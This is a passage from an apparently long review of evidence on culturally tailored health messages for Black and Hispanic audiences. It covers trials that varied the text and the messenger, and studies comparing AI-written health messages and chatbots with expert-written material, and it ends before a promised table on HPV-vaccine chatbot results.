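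In the diet results, women in usual care, who got no magazine, increased their intake by more than women whose magazine was tailored on behaviour alone or culture alone. This is probably because people are bad at reporting how many vegetables they eat, not because either kind of tailoring did harm alone but helped when combined with the other. The culture-only group trailed usual care by 0.34 servings, and the combined group led it by 0.37. If the first difference is mostly noise, the second may be too. The combined version did significantly better than the culture-only version. Nierkens and colleagues add that by 18 months its advantage was clearest among women who started out less motivated, which is plausible but is a subgroup result.

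Kreuter and Haughton expected culturally appropriate information to work by capturing attention, getting people to think about the message and motivating them to change. Attention hardly differed between the versions, with average scores after a month of 3.73 for the combined magazine, 3.78 for behaviour only and 3.57 for culture only. Readers liked the culture-only magazine better, yet it produced the smallest change in diet and no more mammograms than the behaviour-only one. An agency that chose between the magazines by asking women which one they liked would therefore have picked the wrong one.

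### Newsletters for sixteen kinds of identity

The magazine study measured how much racial pride each woman had. Resnicow and colleagues instead asked what being Black meant to each person. They sorted participants into 16 types based on combinations of five core identities: assimilated, Black American, Afrocentric, bicultural and multicultural. Some types also included mistrust of other groups or institutions.

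Nierkens and colleagues describe a trial in which 560 Black adults in the Detroit and Atlanta areas received three monthly newsletters about fruit and vegetables. Both groups got recipe cards with small bags of spices, and newsletters that used their names and responded to their eating habits, food preferences and obstacles. The only planned difference was that one group's newsletters also matched the reader's ethnic identity, while the other's addressed Black Americans in general and mostly avoided pictures of people. Readers with a Black American identity saw pictures of almost only Black people and read about Black Americans' risk of chronic disease. Assimilated readers saw mainly people from other cultures. Tailoring to ethnic identity therefore sometimes meant showing fewer Black people, which tailoring by race alone would not have suggested.

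After three months, the matched group had added 1.1 servings a day and the comparison group 0.8, but the difference was not statistically significant. Among Afrocentric participants the difference was significant, with those who received matched newsletters adding 1.4 servings and those in the comparison group adding 0.43. If three in ten participants were Afrocentric, their extra gain would account for the whole overall difference, and the other participants would have gained nothing from the matching.

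That reading fits the rest of the evidence on who benefits, but this trial doesn't establish it. A result can easily be significant in one subgroup and not overall even if the true effect is the same for everyone. To show that the benefit is specific to Afrocentric readers, researchers would have to test whether their gain was reliably larger than other people's, ideally in a new sample with the subgroup named in advance. The participants may also be unusual, since only 31% of those approached took part.

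### Scripture, history and the same advice

Religious material should do well in Black churches if the strongest cultural content works for the people who care about it most. Campbell and colleagues tested this in eastern North Carolina with two bulletins about fruit and vegetables, in a trial that Nierkens and colleagues also reviewed. The spiritual bulletin opened with a message and photograph from the reader's own pastor, discussed the reader's obstacles to healthy eating in biblical language, explained why God wants people to eat well and ended with a grace. It also came with a bookmark quoting Genesis. The expert bulletin discussed the same obstacles with references to nutrition research and ended with a "Featured Fruit". The same artist illustrated both, drawing a church scene for the spiritual bulletin and a family for the expert one.

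Churchgoers who got the spiritual version added 0.6 servings a day, compared with 0.7 for those who got the scientific version. With about 108 people per group, the trial could have missed a modest benefit from the spiritual version, but the results give no hint of one. Perhaps scripture in a nutrition bulletin adds little for people who already hear it every week. Fitzgibbon and colleagues added weekly Bible passages to a weight-loss course for Black women that already drew on family, food traditions and history. The passages made no significant difference, though with 59 women the trial could have detected only a very large effect.

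Two smoking trials allow an unusually direct comparison because both used the same guide, *Pathways to Freedom*, which features Black role models and covers smoking patterns and tobacco advertising specific to Black Americans. Orleans and colleagues gave it to Black smokers who called a cancer helpline, along with counselling fitted to motives and barriers common among Black smokers. Callers in the comparison group got a general guide and standard counselling. After six months, the two groups had quit at about the same rate, 16.2% and 14.4%. After twelve months, the rates were 25% and 15.4%. This difference was significant, but it is weak evidence of a benefit because only about one in six participants was still in the study and the groups had not clearly differed at six months.

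Nollen and colleagues paired the guide with a video built on communalism, spirituality, storytelling and a connection to ancestors. They gave both to 250 Black smokers and general materials to another 250, and everyone got nicotine patches. More people read most or all of the tailored guide (69% against 60%). But after four weeks 25.6% of each group had stopped smoking, and after six months the rates were 18.0% and 14.4%, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Tailoring seems to have got more people to read the guide, but the extra reading had little visible effect on smoking. The patches may have helped so much that the wording could add little.

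Results for cancer screening are no better. According to *Cultural adaptations to augment health and mental health services*, teams led by Jandorf and by Holt adapted programmes to raise colorectal screening among African Americans, but neither significantly improved uptake. A third team adapted genetic counselling about breast cancer for Black women and found no significant increase in testing.

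### The stroke films

The Tailored Approaches to Stroke Health Education (TASHE) trial used drama rather than print to try to get Black and Hispanic stroke patients to the hospital sooner. A clot-dissolving drug can reduce the damage from a stroke, but only within about three to four and a half hours. Black and Hispanic patients are less likely than White patients to call an ambulance, so they often arrive too late. The research team made two twelve-minute dramas, *Gospel of Stroke* in English for Black churchgoers and *Derrame Cerebral* in Spanish for Hispanic churchgoers.

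*Tailored approaches to stroke health education (TASHE)* (Ravenell, Leighton-Herrmann and colleagues, 2015) describes carefully prepared films, with stories drawn from five focus groups with 31 stroke survivors. Pastors and survivors sat on an advisory committee, and the director had won seven Emmys. The script aimed to teach people to call 911 even for slightly slurred speech, and to address the embarrassment of a false alarm. Participants were to watch the film at least twice at home and once at church, because marketing research suggests that a message may need three exposures to sink in. The comparison group got ordinary stroke pamphlets in English or Spanish.

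In *Analysis of self-efficacy for stroke recognition and action*, Tshiswaka, Teresi and colleagues compared films with pamphlets as ways to raise people's confidence that they could recognise a stroke and respond to it. They randomised 312 people from 13 churches in poor New York neighbourhoods, roughly half of them Black and half Hispanic, and 310 completed the study. Confidence rose in both groups over the year, and the films had no significant advantage over the pamphlets.

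The trial compared filmed stories with printed information, so better results for the films would not have shown that culture was responsible. Their failure to do better is more informative, because they had professional drama, repeated viewing and community involvement as well as cultural content. The trial could still have missed a benefit. Assigning whole churches rather than individuals makes a trial less sensitive, and answering questions about stroke three times in a year may have taught both groups something. Confidence may also be the wrong measure. Someone who watches a film about how subtle a stroke can look might reasonably become less sure that she would spot one, and more willing to call 911 anyway. The outcome that matters is whether people call, but too few of 312 people will have a stroke in a given year for a trial of this size to measure that.

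The results of *Smart Walk* (Joseph, Todd and colleagues, 2023) look far better. In this trial, 30 Black women with obesity received a phone app that encouraged exercise, and another 30 received an app about other health topics. The exercise app was deeply tailored in a practical way, covering hair care (a reason some Black women avoid getting sweaty), body shape, racial pride and the expectation that women look after everyone else first. After four months, its users reported 43 more minutes of exercise a week than the comparison group, relative to where each group began, a difference of 0.69 standard deviations.

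That is several times the usual effect of cultural tailoring. But the comparison app covered cancer screening, skincare and talking to doctors, and didn't include the activity tracker, so this trial has the same flaw as the earlier trials of online exercise programmes. TASHE compared its films with pamphlets on the same subject and found no difference. If the exercise app had been compared with an equally good app without content about hair or racial pride, the gap would almost certainly have been smaller.

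### What the Hispanic trials changed

The best results with Hispanic participants come from research on quitting smoking. Wetter and colleagues studied 297 people in Texas who had called a helpline and requested Spanish. According to Nierkens and colleagues, everyone got a counselling call and was offered Spanish-language booklets. Half also got three more calls, which drew on values such as respect, family and pleasant social relations. After twelve weeks, 27.4% of the people who got the extra calls had stopped smoking, compared with 20.5% of the others.

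The difference was statistically significant only after the researchers adjusted for demographic and smoking-related variables, and then only barely (p = .048). The adjusted odds ratio was 3.8, while the raw percentages imply about 1.5, and such a large change from adjustment in a randomised trial is a reason for caution. Another problem is that one group got four calls and the other got one.

Woodruff and colleagues found a larger effect among Latino smokers in California. Three months into the trial, 20.5% of those in the culturally adapted programme had quit, against 8.7% of those referred to a Spanish-language helpline, and breath tests confirmed the results. The programme included home visits from trained lay advisers, while only 24% of the comparison group ever called the helpline, so most of that group had no counselling.

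All five Latino trials in the review by Nierkens and colleagues have this problem, since none changed only the words. Two added or substituted calls or home visits, as just described, and the other three added community health workers or lay advisers, so their effects depend partly on who delivered the message. The pamphlet experiment with Mexican American mothers did vary text and pictures separately, but it measured recall. TASHE had roughly 150 Hispanic participants, all in New York churches, and its tailored message was a film. These studies give an agency very little evidence on whether a text message built on *familismo* would get more Hispanic patients to a clinic than a clear one in ordinary Spanish. I would not assume that results from Black audiences answer the question, since language accounts for much more of the tailoring in Spanish-speaking communities and may already provide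 most of the benefit.

### When the cue does harm

The worst outcome so far has been wasted effort, but telling people that a message is meant for their group can also put them off. Even the standard evidential strategy of telling African Americans that they have higher rates of colorectal cancer than White people can do this. A team that included Kreuter found this effect when it tested a very similar message.

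Nicholson and colleagues (2008), in *Unintended Effects of Emphasizing Disparities in Cancer Communication to African-Americans*, gave 300 Black adults one of four mock news articles about colon cancer deaths. The first presented the disease as an important problem for African Americans. The second reported that Black people were doing worse than White people, the third that Black people were improving but less than White people, and the fourth only that Black people were improving over time. Readers of the two articles that compared Black people with White people had more negative feelings about the information and were less likely to want screening. The fourth article produced more positive feelings and more interest in screening.

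The article that called colon cancer an important problem for African Americans singled out the group as plainly as the others did, but without the same harm, so the comparison with White people seems to have caused it. A Black reader who learns that her group is behind again, after decades of similar headlines, might conclude that the system won't do much for her, or that the writer blames her community. Nicholson and colleagues found that negative feelings appeared to explain the lower interest in screening. All four articles mentioned race, so the experiment can't show whether a disparity article is worse than a generic one. It also measured what people wanted to do right after reading, and some may have felt differently by the time a test kit arrived.

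Health communicators target information because people pay attention to what concerns them. In *Information Targeting Increases the Weight of Stigma*, Derricks and Earl (2019) argue that targeting backfires when the people targeted feel judged. If a clinic hands an HIV leaflet to a Black patient but not to the White patient next to her, the Black patient has good reason to wonder what the receptionist assumed about her, even if the leaflet is accurate and the clinic means well. Making the leaflet more obviously about Black women would make this worse.

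A health message can make Black readers think about racism even if it doesn't mention race. In *Gain versus Loss-Framed Messaging and Colorectal Cancer Screening among African Americans*, Lucas, Hayman and colleagues (2016) showed an online lesson to 132 Black and 50 White adults who were overdue for screening. Some read about the benefits of getting screened, and others about the risks of not getting screened. White participants were more receptive after reading about the risks, and Black participants after reading about the benefits. The warning about risks increased Black participants' perceptions of racism, which helped explain why it worked less well for them.

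Half the Black participants also saw a culturally targeted message about personal prevention, which reduced the harm done by the generic warning. The result is preliminary, as the researchers acknowledge, because only 132 people were spread over four conditions. Still, it is a good reason not to conclude from the other two studies that agencies should stop mentioning culture. A generic message can also remind people how the health system has treated them.

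### Relevance and resistance

These findings fit a simple account in which people can react in two ways to a cue that a message is for their group. They may take it as a sign that the advice applies to them, which makes them read more carefully and more likely to act. Or they may see in it what the sender thinks people like them are like, and start looking for what is wrong with the advice. The same person can have both reactions, so a small average effect could reflect a benefit and a harm that partly cancel out.

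*Being targeted* (Yan, 2022) tested two posters encouraging people to wear masks, though not with Black or Hispanic participants. In October 2020, 205 European Americans and 213 Asian Americans each saw one of the posters. The individualistic poster appealed to "my life, my health" and showed people on their own. The collectivistic one appealed to "our loved ones, our community" and showed groups. The layout and reading level were the same. Participants then rated both how relevant the poster was to them and how much they had criticised it or thought of points against it.

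Matching a poster about masks to the group's cultural values did not produce the better result among either European Americans or Asian Americans. European Americans scored lower on collectivism, so standard advice on cultural tailoring would give them the individualistic poster. After that poster, their intention to wear masks, on a five-point scale, went from 3.32 to 3.43, which is within the range of chance. The collectivistic poster raised it from 3.22 to 3.56. Both posters worked on Asian Americans, but the rise was larger after the supposedly mismatched individualistic poster (3.87 to 4.39) than after the collectivistic one (3.83 to 4.13).

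European Americans found the collectivistic poster more relevant, which accounted for 0.08 points of its advantage in intention, and they argued with it less, which accounted for another 0.05. Yan suggests that people resist when someone uses their own values to push them towards something they already dislike. A man who opposes masks because he values his independence may resist a poster that presents independence as a reason to wear one. Asian Americans were already wearing masks more often, so they had less reason to resist.

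Yan also considers a more mundane explanation, which is that masks protect other people, so an appeal to the community suits the subject whoever reads it. The evidence for the two paths is also fairly weak. The confidence intervals for both only just exclude zero, and neither path explained changes in attitudes. The experiment randomised the posters but not people's reactions to them, so an existing hatred of masks might have led someone both to call the poster irrelevant and to argue with it. Arguing with a poster about masks is also milder than feeling judged by a clinic because of your race. The study makes the two-path account more credible but doesn't show how strong either path is for the people this literature is mostly about.

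### Why some messages helped and others hurt

The most promising tailored messages were based on what the reader had said about herself. For example, the magazines that mentioned faith went to women who had told the researchers they were religious. The disparity articles and the waiting-room leaflet started instead from the reader's race, and added bad news or a suspicion.

Asking first can't be the whole explanation, because the church bulletins also used readers' own answers and did no better than the scientific version. What the message implies about the group probably matters too. Black churchgoers are unlikely to feel insulted by a message that God wants them to eat vegetables, but they might feel insulted by being told that they are dying at higher rates than White people. Yet the identity-matched newsletters told some readers about Black Americans' disease risks, and the exercise app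 used statistics on racial disparities, without any obvious harm. Perhaps a supportive setting makes such facts easier to accept, or perhaps they did some harm that the rest of the material outweighed. Detecting that harm would require testing a version without those facts.

The magazine and newsletter trials followed people for months and counted servings and mammograms, while the studies that found harm recorded feelings and intentions after a single reading. A bad first impression might fade, as the memory gap in the magazine trial did, or it might make someone throw away later issues. A long trial wouldn't distinguish a reader who skipped a mammogram after feeling judged from anyone else who didn't get one.

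A better experiment, which none of these trials attempted, would send the same tailored advice to people who have answered questions about their culture, and tell half of them that they are getting it because they are Black or Hispanic. It would ask whether they felt judged and whether they trusted the sender, then record who came in for the test.

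## Trials of who delivers the message

The trials discussed so far mostly changed the text, which a language model can imitate. If people respond mainly to the person delivering a tailored message, an AI-written version will lose most of the benefit. Several large experiments have varied the messenger instead, and the most striking results come from a temporary clinic in Oakland, California.

### The Oakland clinic

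For *Does Diversity Matter for Health?* (2019), Alsan, Garrick and Graziani recruited more than 1,300 men, mostly in Black barbershops, in the autumn and winter of 2017–2018. Each man got a coupon for a free health check and was promised $50 if he came, along with a ride if he needed one. About half came, and 637 of them completed the study. The men who came were poorer and more likely to be unemployed than those who stayed away.

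At the clinic, a tablet randomly assigned each man to one of 14 male doctors, six of them Black and eight White or Asian American. It showed him the doctor's photograph and a standard line about the doctor's qualifications, and he selected which of four tests he wanted. The tablet then offered him a flu shot, with either no payment, $5 or $10 for choosing it. He could change his mind after meeting the doctor. The doctors had instructions to encourage every service but no script.

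Because the men chose twice, the researchers could separate the effect of seeing a Black doctor's face from the effect of meeting him.

| Service | Difference a Black doctor's photo made | Take-up after meeting a non-Black doctor | Take-up after meeting a Black doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure | +2.5 points | 72% | 83% |
| Body mass index | +2.3 points | 60% | 76% |
| Diabetes (finger prick) | +5.0 points | 42% | 62% |
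| Cholesterol (finger prick) | +1.0 points | 36% | 62% |
| Flu shot, with no payment | −0.9 points | 18% | 28% |

Non-Black doctors persuaded a fair number of men to have their blood pressure taken but hardly any to have a finger prick or an injection, whereas Black doctors had success with all three.

With only 14 doctors, one unusually persuasive man could create a gap like this. To check, Alsan and colleagues tried all 3,003 ways of labelling six of the 14 doctors "Black" and counted how often the gap was at least as big as the real one. This happened 2.3% of the time for cholesterol, 3.9% for diabetes and 4.7% for flu shots. For blood pressure and body mass index it happened more than a fifth of the time, so those two differences could easily be luck. The gap was still about 11 points after leaving out the most persuasive Black doctor and the least persuasive non-Black one.

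The photograph alone made no detectable difference. The men were paying attention to the tablet, since an offer of $5 raised the share choosing a flu shot by 19 points. But the estimate of the photo's effect is imprecise. Across the four tests, a Black doctor's photo could have raised take-up by as much as 11 points or lowered it by as much as 5. The results after the men met their doctors are more informative. The gap grew by 17 points for the services that needed blood or an injection.

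Alsan and colleagues think Black doctors communicated better with these patients, but their direct evidence is weak. About 45% of men with a Black doctor tried to discuss something other than the tests, compared with 35% of the others, and the trial had so few doctors that this difference could be due to chance. The doctors' notes are more suggestive. When the notes mentioned a patient's regular doctor, they recorded an excuse, such as that the man would get his flu shot there, 60% of the time for non-Black doctors and 14% for Black doctors. The timing of the effect is still the best evidence that communication explains it, but a meeting involves more than talk, and some men may have found it harder to refuse a Black doctor in person. Because the doctors had no script, the trial also can't show whether a White doctor using the same words would have done as well.

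On their feedback forms, men rated their visit about 4.8 out of 5 whatever their doctor's race, and 99% would have recommended the doctor to a friend. A researcher with only these forms would have concluded that the doctor's race made no difference, even though take-up of the five services differed by 10 to 26 percentage points.

The Black doctors don't seem to have been better doctors overall. The two groups scored about equally on medical exam questions, and the non-Black doctors were, if anything, more confident that they could persuade reluctant patients. Twelve people who weren't Black also visited the clinic, and they accepted fewer invasive services from Black doctors than from non-Black ones. The sample is tiny, but the result doesn't fit the idea that the Black doctors were more persuasive with everyone.

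City Journal's *disastrous push to resegregate health care* calls the study "fatally flawed" and accuses the researchers of using unscientific methods. That seems too strong. The trial was registered and randomised, and J-PAL, the research network that helped fund it, checked its code before publication. But checking the code doesn't show that another 14 doctors in another city would get the same result. The headline estimate, that Black doctors could close 19% of the gap in heart-disease deaths between Black and White men, deserves more scepticism than the trial itself. It assumes that every man with a bad test result gets the recommended treatment and sticks to it, which the trial didn't track.

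### Doctors on video

Health agencies mostly send one-way messages, so two trials of videos featuring doctors are a better guide to what they can expect. In *Comparison of Knowledge and Information-Seeking Behavior After General COVID-19 Public Health Messages*, Alsan, Stanford and colleagues randomised 14,267 Black and Hispanic adults in May 2020. Most watched three short videos and then answered questions, while a control group answered the questions first. *Effect of Physician-Delivered COVID-19 Public Health Messages and Messages Acknowledging Racial Inequity* (2021), by Torres, Ogbu-Nwobodo and colleagues, reports a second trial, run in August and September 2020 with 18,223 Black and White adults and no Hispanic participants. Its control group watched videos about sleep, sugar and exercise.

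The table shows what happened when people saw any doctor's COVID-19 videos, compared with the control group.

| Outcome | Black adults, first trial | Hispanic adults, first trial | Black adults, second trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge: average errors | 0.58 → 0.45 out of 7 | 0.61 → 0.48 out of 7 | 3.2 → 3.0 out of 10 |
| Information-seeking: web links requested | 3.3 → 3.4 out of 10 (not significant) | 3.5 → 3.5 out of 10 (not significant) | 1.9 → 2.0 out of 5 (not significant) |
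| Behaviour: reported lapses in masks, handwashing and distancing, days later | Not measured | Not measured | 1.6 → 1.5 out of 4 (not significant) |
| Behaviour: price they would pay for masks | Not measured | Not measured | $15.70 → $16.13 (not significant) |

The price participants would pay for masks comes closest to measuring whether they would act on the message. Participants named the most they would pay, and the researchers then drew a random price for some of them. Those who had offered more than that price got the masks instead of a gift card, so they had nothing to gain by exaggerating. The videos raised the average offer by a statistically significant 50 cents among all participants. The increase was about the same among Black participants alone, but it was not statistically significant.

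Matching doctors to viewers by race or ethnicity had little effect. In the first trial, Black participants who watched Black doctors asked for an average of 3.57 links, against 3.29 for those who watched non-Black doctors. The difference was statistically significant but small, and there was no such difference in knowledge. Hispanic participants asked for almost the same number of links and learned the same amount whether or not the doctors were Hispanic.

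The evidence that concordance matters more to Black audiences than to Hispanic ones is weak, since a gap that large between the two groups would arise by chance nearly one time in ten. "Hispanic" is also a loose match. Two-thirds of the Hispanic participants were of Mexican origin, and a doctor with roots in another country might not have seemed very similar to them. The videos also did not test shared language by itself, and language may be the more important match for people who prefer Spanish.

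Torres and colleagues found no added benefit from a Black doctor on knowledge, links, mask prices or reported precautions, and they concluded that people trust Black and White doctors equally. Their main outcomes didn't include a direct measure of trust, so they inferred this from equal effects. The second trial doesn't quite contradict the first, because its estimate for links among Black participants ranges from 8% fewer to 17% more with a Black doctor, which includes the 8.5% increase in the first trial.

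Viewers may at least be more likely to finish a video when the presenter shares their race or ethnicity. In *Evaluation of online videos to engage viewers and support decision-making*, which covered videos of doctors discussing COVID-19 vaccines, such viewers had 1.89 times the odds of finishing. But fewer people finished when the presenter was Black or Hispanic than when the presenter was White, so the study doesn't clearly show which presenter an agency should choose if it can afford only one.

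### Admitting what went wrong

Both video trials also tested whether a messenger could earn trust by acknowledging injustice. In the first, some doctors told Black viewers about unequal treatment in health care, or told Hispanic viewers that they understood why fears about immigration status kept people from seeking care. Neither statement changed what viewers knew or how many links they wanted. In the second, an actor read a statement by the American Medical Association calling racism an urgent threat to public health. The statement did not change viewers' knowledge or any measure of individual behaviour.

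Other results are more favorable. *Interventions employed to address vaccine hesitancy among Black populations*, a scoping review, describes an experiment by Dhanani and colleagues in which Black participants were less hesitant after reading about past abuses in medical research and current safeguards. General information about vaccine safety didn't have this effect. Explaining the safeguards may have made the difference, because it gives people a reason to let go of suspicions that an apology alone would confirm. However, the comparison group got no message, so an effect was easier to show than in the video trials.

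Torres and colleagues also tested a video that said Black people were three times as likely as White people to catch COVID-19 and four times as likely to die of it. Black participants who saw this version reported 12% more lapses in precautions a few days later. This resembles the harm from the colon cancer articles that compared Black readers with White ones. But it is one result among dozens, about half the people the researchers tried to recontact never answered, and a joint test of all the tailored features found no effect.

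### The white coat

When asked whom they trust, people usually rate doctors highly. In *The Effect of Racial Concordance on Patient Trust in Online Videos*, a trial of videos about prostate cancer, Black and White adults both trusted doctors more than patients as speakers, and Black adults trusted a Black speaker more than a White one. Based on these results, an agency would choose a Black doctor to address Black adults.

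*Experimental Evidence on the Effectiveness of Nonexperts for Improving Vaccine Demand* (Alsan and Eichmeyer, 2024) reports an experiment in which 2,893 Black and White men watched a 40-second video about flu shots. None had a college education or had yet been vaccinated that season. The speakers were actors, and the same Black actor might appear in a lab coat with a stethoscope or in a white short-sleeved shirt, reading a nearly identical script.

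Black viewers rated the man in the shirt 0.54 standard deviations lower than the "doctor" as a source of medical advice. But they remembered more of what he said, and their willingness to get a COVID-19 vaccine was 8.8 percentage points higher. At least two weeks later, they were 15 points more likely than those who had seen the "doctor" to report that they or someone in their household had had a flu shot. This difference was largest among men who had never had a flu shot.

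The flu-shot result is less certain than it sounds. A large share of the men never answered the second survey, and pharmacies recorded almost no use of the free coupons the researchers handed out (perhaps because they billed insurers instead). Oddly, the lay speaker also barely changed men's stated intention to get a flu shot, the subject of the video, yet seemed to lead many more of them to get one. The COVID-19 result doesn't depend on the second survey, but it concerns intention rather than behavior. Together, the results are decent evidence that a lay speaker does no worse than a doctor with this audience, and weaker evidence that he does better.

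In the same experiment, Black viewers rated a Black "doctor" 0.18 standard deviations higher than a White one, and White viewers showed no preference for their own race. When the White "doctor" admitted that the medical community might have broken people's trust, Black viewers liked the message about as much as they liked the plain message from a Black "doctor". Neither the Black "doctor" nor the admission clearly raised vaccination overall, although both raised vaccination intentions among men who had been vaccinated recently. Alsan and Eichmeyer left out Hispanic men, so an agency can't assume the results apply to them.

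### The pastor's photograph

Unlike a pastor, none of these speakers had an existing tie to the audience. *Varying the message source in computer-tailored nutrition education* (Campbell, 1999) used the two church bulletins from North Carolina to test whether the source mattered. One version came from the reader's own pastor and the other from nutrition experts. Nierkens and colleagues report that the pastor's version did no better at getting people to eat fruit and vegetables.

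Since a computer tailored both bulletins, the trial is an early example of a trusted person putting his name and face on text that software had tailored to the reader. Churchgoers had little reason to think the pastor had studied their eating habits, and they probably didn't need much trust in anyone to follow advice about eating fruit. A pastor's word may matter more when the advice is frightening or when people suspect the motives behind it, as with a vaccine or a medical trial.

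Pastors can do more than appear on a leaflet. Body & Soul, a healthy-eating programme for Black churches, combines a committed and involved pastor with church activities, a healthier church environment and counselling by fellow members. *Engaging the Community to Improve Nutrition and Physical Activity* cites research showing that the full programme raises fruit and vegetable consumption, but testing the parts together doesn't show how much the pastor contributed. The programme is also hard to sustain. All eight churches in *Promoting Fruit and Vegetable Consumption Among Members of Black Churches* had their pastor's support, and some pastors preached about health, but only two churches started the peer counselling.

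### Identity, communication and accountability

Black viewers seem to give higher ratings when they share an identity with the messenger, and they may become a little more curious, but the evidence that shared identity changes behaviour by itself is weak. The photographs in Oakland didn't change what the men chose, and the Black doctors on video had no clear effect. Race also isn't the only identity involved, because the actor may have seemed closer to the viewers in class and education when he wore a shirt than when he wore a lab coat.

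An AI-written message can imitate these cues, and AI-generated presenters can match a viewer's apparent race. The white-coat experiment suggests that such cues can work even when the speaker's identity is partly false, since its speakers were actors reading researchers' words. But viewers didn't learn about the acting until afterwards, and the script had the speaker say that he got the flu shot every year to protect his family, which would be a lie coming from a language model.

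Better communication is the explanation that best fits the Oakland results. The gap appeared when the men could ask questions and the doctors could answer their particular fears, and it almost disappeared in videos that allowed neither. A printed reminder written by AI has the same limitation as the videos, but a chatbot can ask a man why he doesn't want the finger prick and respond to what he says. However, identity may have made the conversation possible. If the men in Oakland raised their doubts because the doctor was Black, they might not raise them with a chatbot, even one that could answer them well. Some people, though, could find it easier to admit an embarrassing belief to a machine.

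Accountability means that the messenger has something to lose if the advice is bad. It doesn't explain the Oakland result well, because the doctors were strangers working Saturdays at a clinic that opened only 11 times, and the non-Black doctors also had medical licences to protect. The actors had nothing at stake. Campbell's pastors did have a reputation among their readers, and it didn't lead those readers to eat extra vegetables, but that was a poor test for the reasons above. These trials show that people can be persuaded without accountability, but not whether it matters when the stakes are high and the sender is an institution they distrust.

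A language model can't be held accountable for a message because it has no standing in the community to lose, but a person can take responsibility for what it writes. For example, if a church deacon reads and corrects an AI-drafted reminder and agrees to put his name to it, a recipient can complain to him on Sunday about any mistakes.

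## Experiments comparing AI-written and expert-written health messages

A deacon deciding whether to sign an AI-drafted reminder needs to know whether it is as persuasive as one written by a health educator, and whether people will think less of it once they learn that AI drafted it. Research on AI-written messages often treats these as one question, though a draft can do well on one and badly on the other.

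In an early experiment, published in 2023, Karinshak and colleagues had GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT, write messages in favour of COVID-19 vaccination. They compared these with messages from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main US public health agency. According to the summary in *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* (2025), people who didn't know the source rated the AI messages as better and more persuasive. People who did know preferred the CDC's messages and reported less trust in vaccine information from AI. The summary gives no results by race. GPT-3 is now many generations out of date, and later studies have mostly tested either how people rate messages without knowing the source or how knowing the source affects their ratings, but not both.

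### When readers don't know who wrote the text

Gullison and Fu (2025), in *Working with Large Language Models to Enhance Messaging Effectiveness for Vaccine Confidence*, took six real vaccine messages, mostly tweets, and asked ChatGPT to make each one more interesting at about the same length. Then 138 online workers, who didn't know that AI was involved, read each original beside its edited version and chose the more convincing one. According to the abstract, the ChatGPT versions scored slightly higher, but the average preference was 0.11 on a scale from −5 to 5, well within the range of chance. The ChatGPT version also appeared first in four of the six pairs and scored much better when it did, so the order may explain even this small lead. Gullison and Fu asked participants their race but didn't report results by race.

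Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2025) reported a much better test in *Effects of Static and Conversational AI-Generated Messages on Colorectal Cancer Screening Intent*. In May and June 2025 they recruited 915 US adults aged 45 to 75 who had never been screened for colorectal cancer, or weren't sure whether they had been, and randomly assigned them to four groups. One group read a patient information page from the medical journal JAMA. Another read a message of the same length, 642 words, written by OpenAI's GPT-4.1. A third talked to a GPT-4.1 chatbot instructed to use motivational interviewing, a counselling style that helps people state their own reasons for changing. The control group read a story about a cat and a dog in a storm. Everyone had to spend at least three minutes on the material.

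For both AI versions, the model received the reader's age, gender, education, politics, type of community, self-rated health and time since last seeing a doctor. For the single message, it also received the full text of the JAMA page, so that message was in effect the expert text rewritten for one person. Before and after reading, participants rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to have each kind of screening within a year. The table shows how much each version raised those ratings compared with the control group.

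| Material | Intention to do a stool test | Intention to have a colonoscopy |
|---|---|---|
| AI chatbot | +13.8 points | +4.6 points |
| Single AI message | +12.9 | +5.9 |
| Expert-written page | +7.5 | +5.3 |

Both AI versions did better than the expert page for stool tests, but neither did for colonoscopy. Sehgal and colleagues suggest that AI may persuade best when the decision is unfamiliar or easy. Many people know little about stool tests, which they can do at home in a few minutes. They are more likely to have made up their minds about colonoscopy, and the preparation for it is unpleasant regardless of the message.

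The chatbot had no detectable advantage over the single message, although people spent three minutes longer with it. However, the trial was too small to rule out a difference of about four or five points in either direction. The single message is more practical for an agency. Sehgal and colleagues point out that a health system could generate a library of messages for common types of patient, check them all and reuse them. Checking every message would restore a safeguard that older computer-tailored programmes had.

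The AI message's lead over the expert page is evidence that AI can write a persuasive health message, but weaker evidence that AI writes better than experts. The researchers told GPT-4.1 to persuade, whereas the JAMA page was written to inform. It lists the harms of screening and explains that the evidence of benefit is weaker for people in their late forties. The AI message was also slightly easier to read, at about a ninth-grade level compared with nearly eleventh grade. A human copywriter with the same instructions and facts might have done just as well.

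The size of the lead is also uncertain. People who got the expert page started out less interested in stool tests, with an average rating of 28, compared with 34 in the AI groups. When the researchers compared simple changes in ratings, the single message's lead shrank from 5.3 points to 4.2 and was borderline statistically significant.

#### What the trial can say about race

The colorectal trial tested demographic rather than cultural tailoring, because the model had no information about participants' race, religion, family or history. The sample was 83% White and included 83 Black participants, 21 of whom read the single AI message. The paper doesn't report Hispanic participants as a separate group. A trial would need about 250 Black adults in each group to detect among them a gap between the AI message and the expert page as large as the one in the full sample.

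The paper compares White participants with everyone else. Among the 152 people who weren't White, the single AI message raised intention to take a stool test by about 16 points and the expert page by about 5. Among White participants, the gains were about 12 and 8 points. If anything, these results suggest that AI kept its advantage with other groups, but none of the differences between White and other participants was significant at the 5% level. Combining Black, Asian and other participants in one category also makes it hard to tell how any one group responded.

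Another exploratory result was that the chatbot worked better on people with less trust in the CDC. Its effect on stool-test intention fell by about 5.5 points with each extra point of trust, but the single AI message showed no such pattern. The chatbot group knew they were talking to an AI, so perhaps some people who doubt official sources prefer to ask an AI their questions. That would matter a great deal for communities with good reason to doubt those sources. But the researchers tested a dozen characteristics, so the pattern may be due to chance. The sample was also mostly White and the study took place in 2025, so distrust of the CDC may have had more to do with politics or the pandemic than with abuses like the Tuskegee syphilis study.

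The trial measured intentions immediately after reading. Sehgal and colleagues cite an English study in which about 80% of people who intended to have a bowel examination later attended, but people whose intentions rise after three minutes of reading may not follow through at the same rate.

### Chatbots against a government leaflet

Much of the same University of Pennsylvania team followed parents for longer in a trial of HPV vaccination, which protects children against several cancers later in life. *Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination* (Sehgal, Rai and colleagues, 2025; published in JAMA Network Open in June 2026) included 1,297 parents in the United States, Britain and Canada whose children had not had the vaccine or might not have had it. The parents were randomly assigned to read their own government's material on HPV, talk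 to one of two chatbots running on GPT-4o, or receive no message. One chatbot used the model's normal style, with paragraphs and bullet points, while the other used a conversational tone and wrote no more than three sentences at a time.

The researchers again set a three-minute minimum and asked about intentions three times. The table shows gains over the control group on a scale from 0 to 100.

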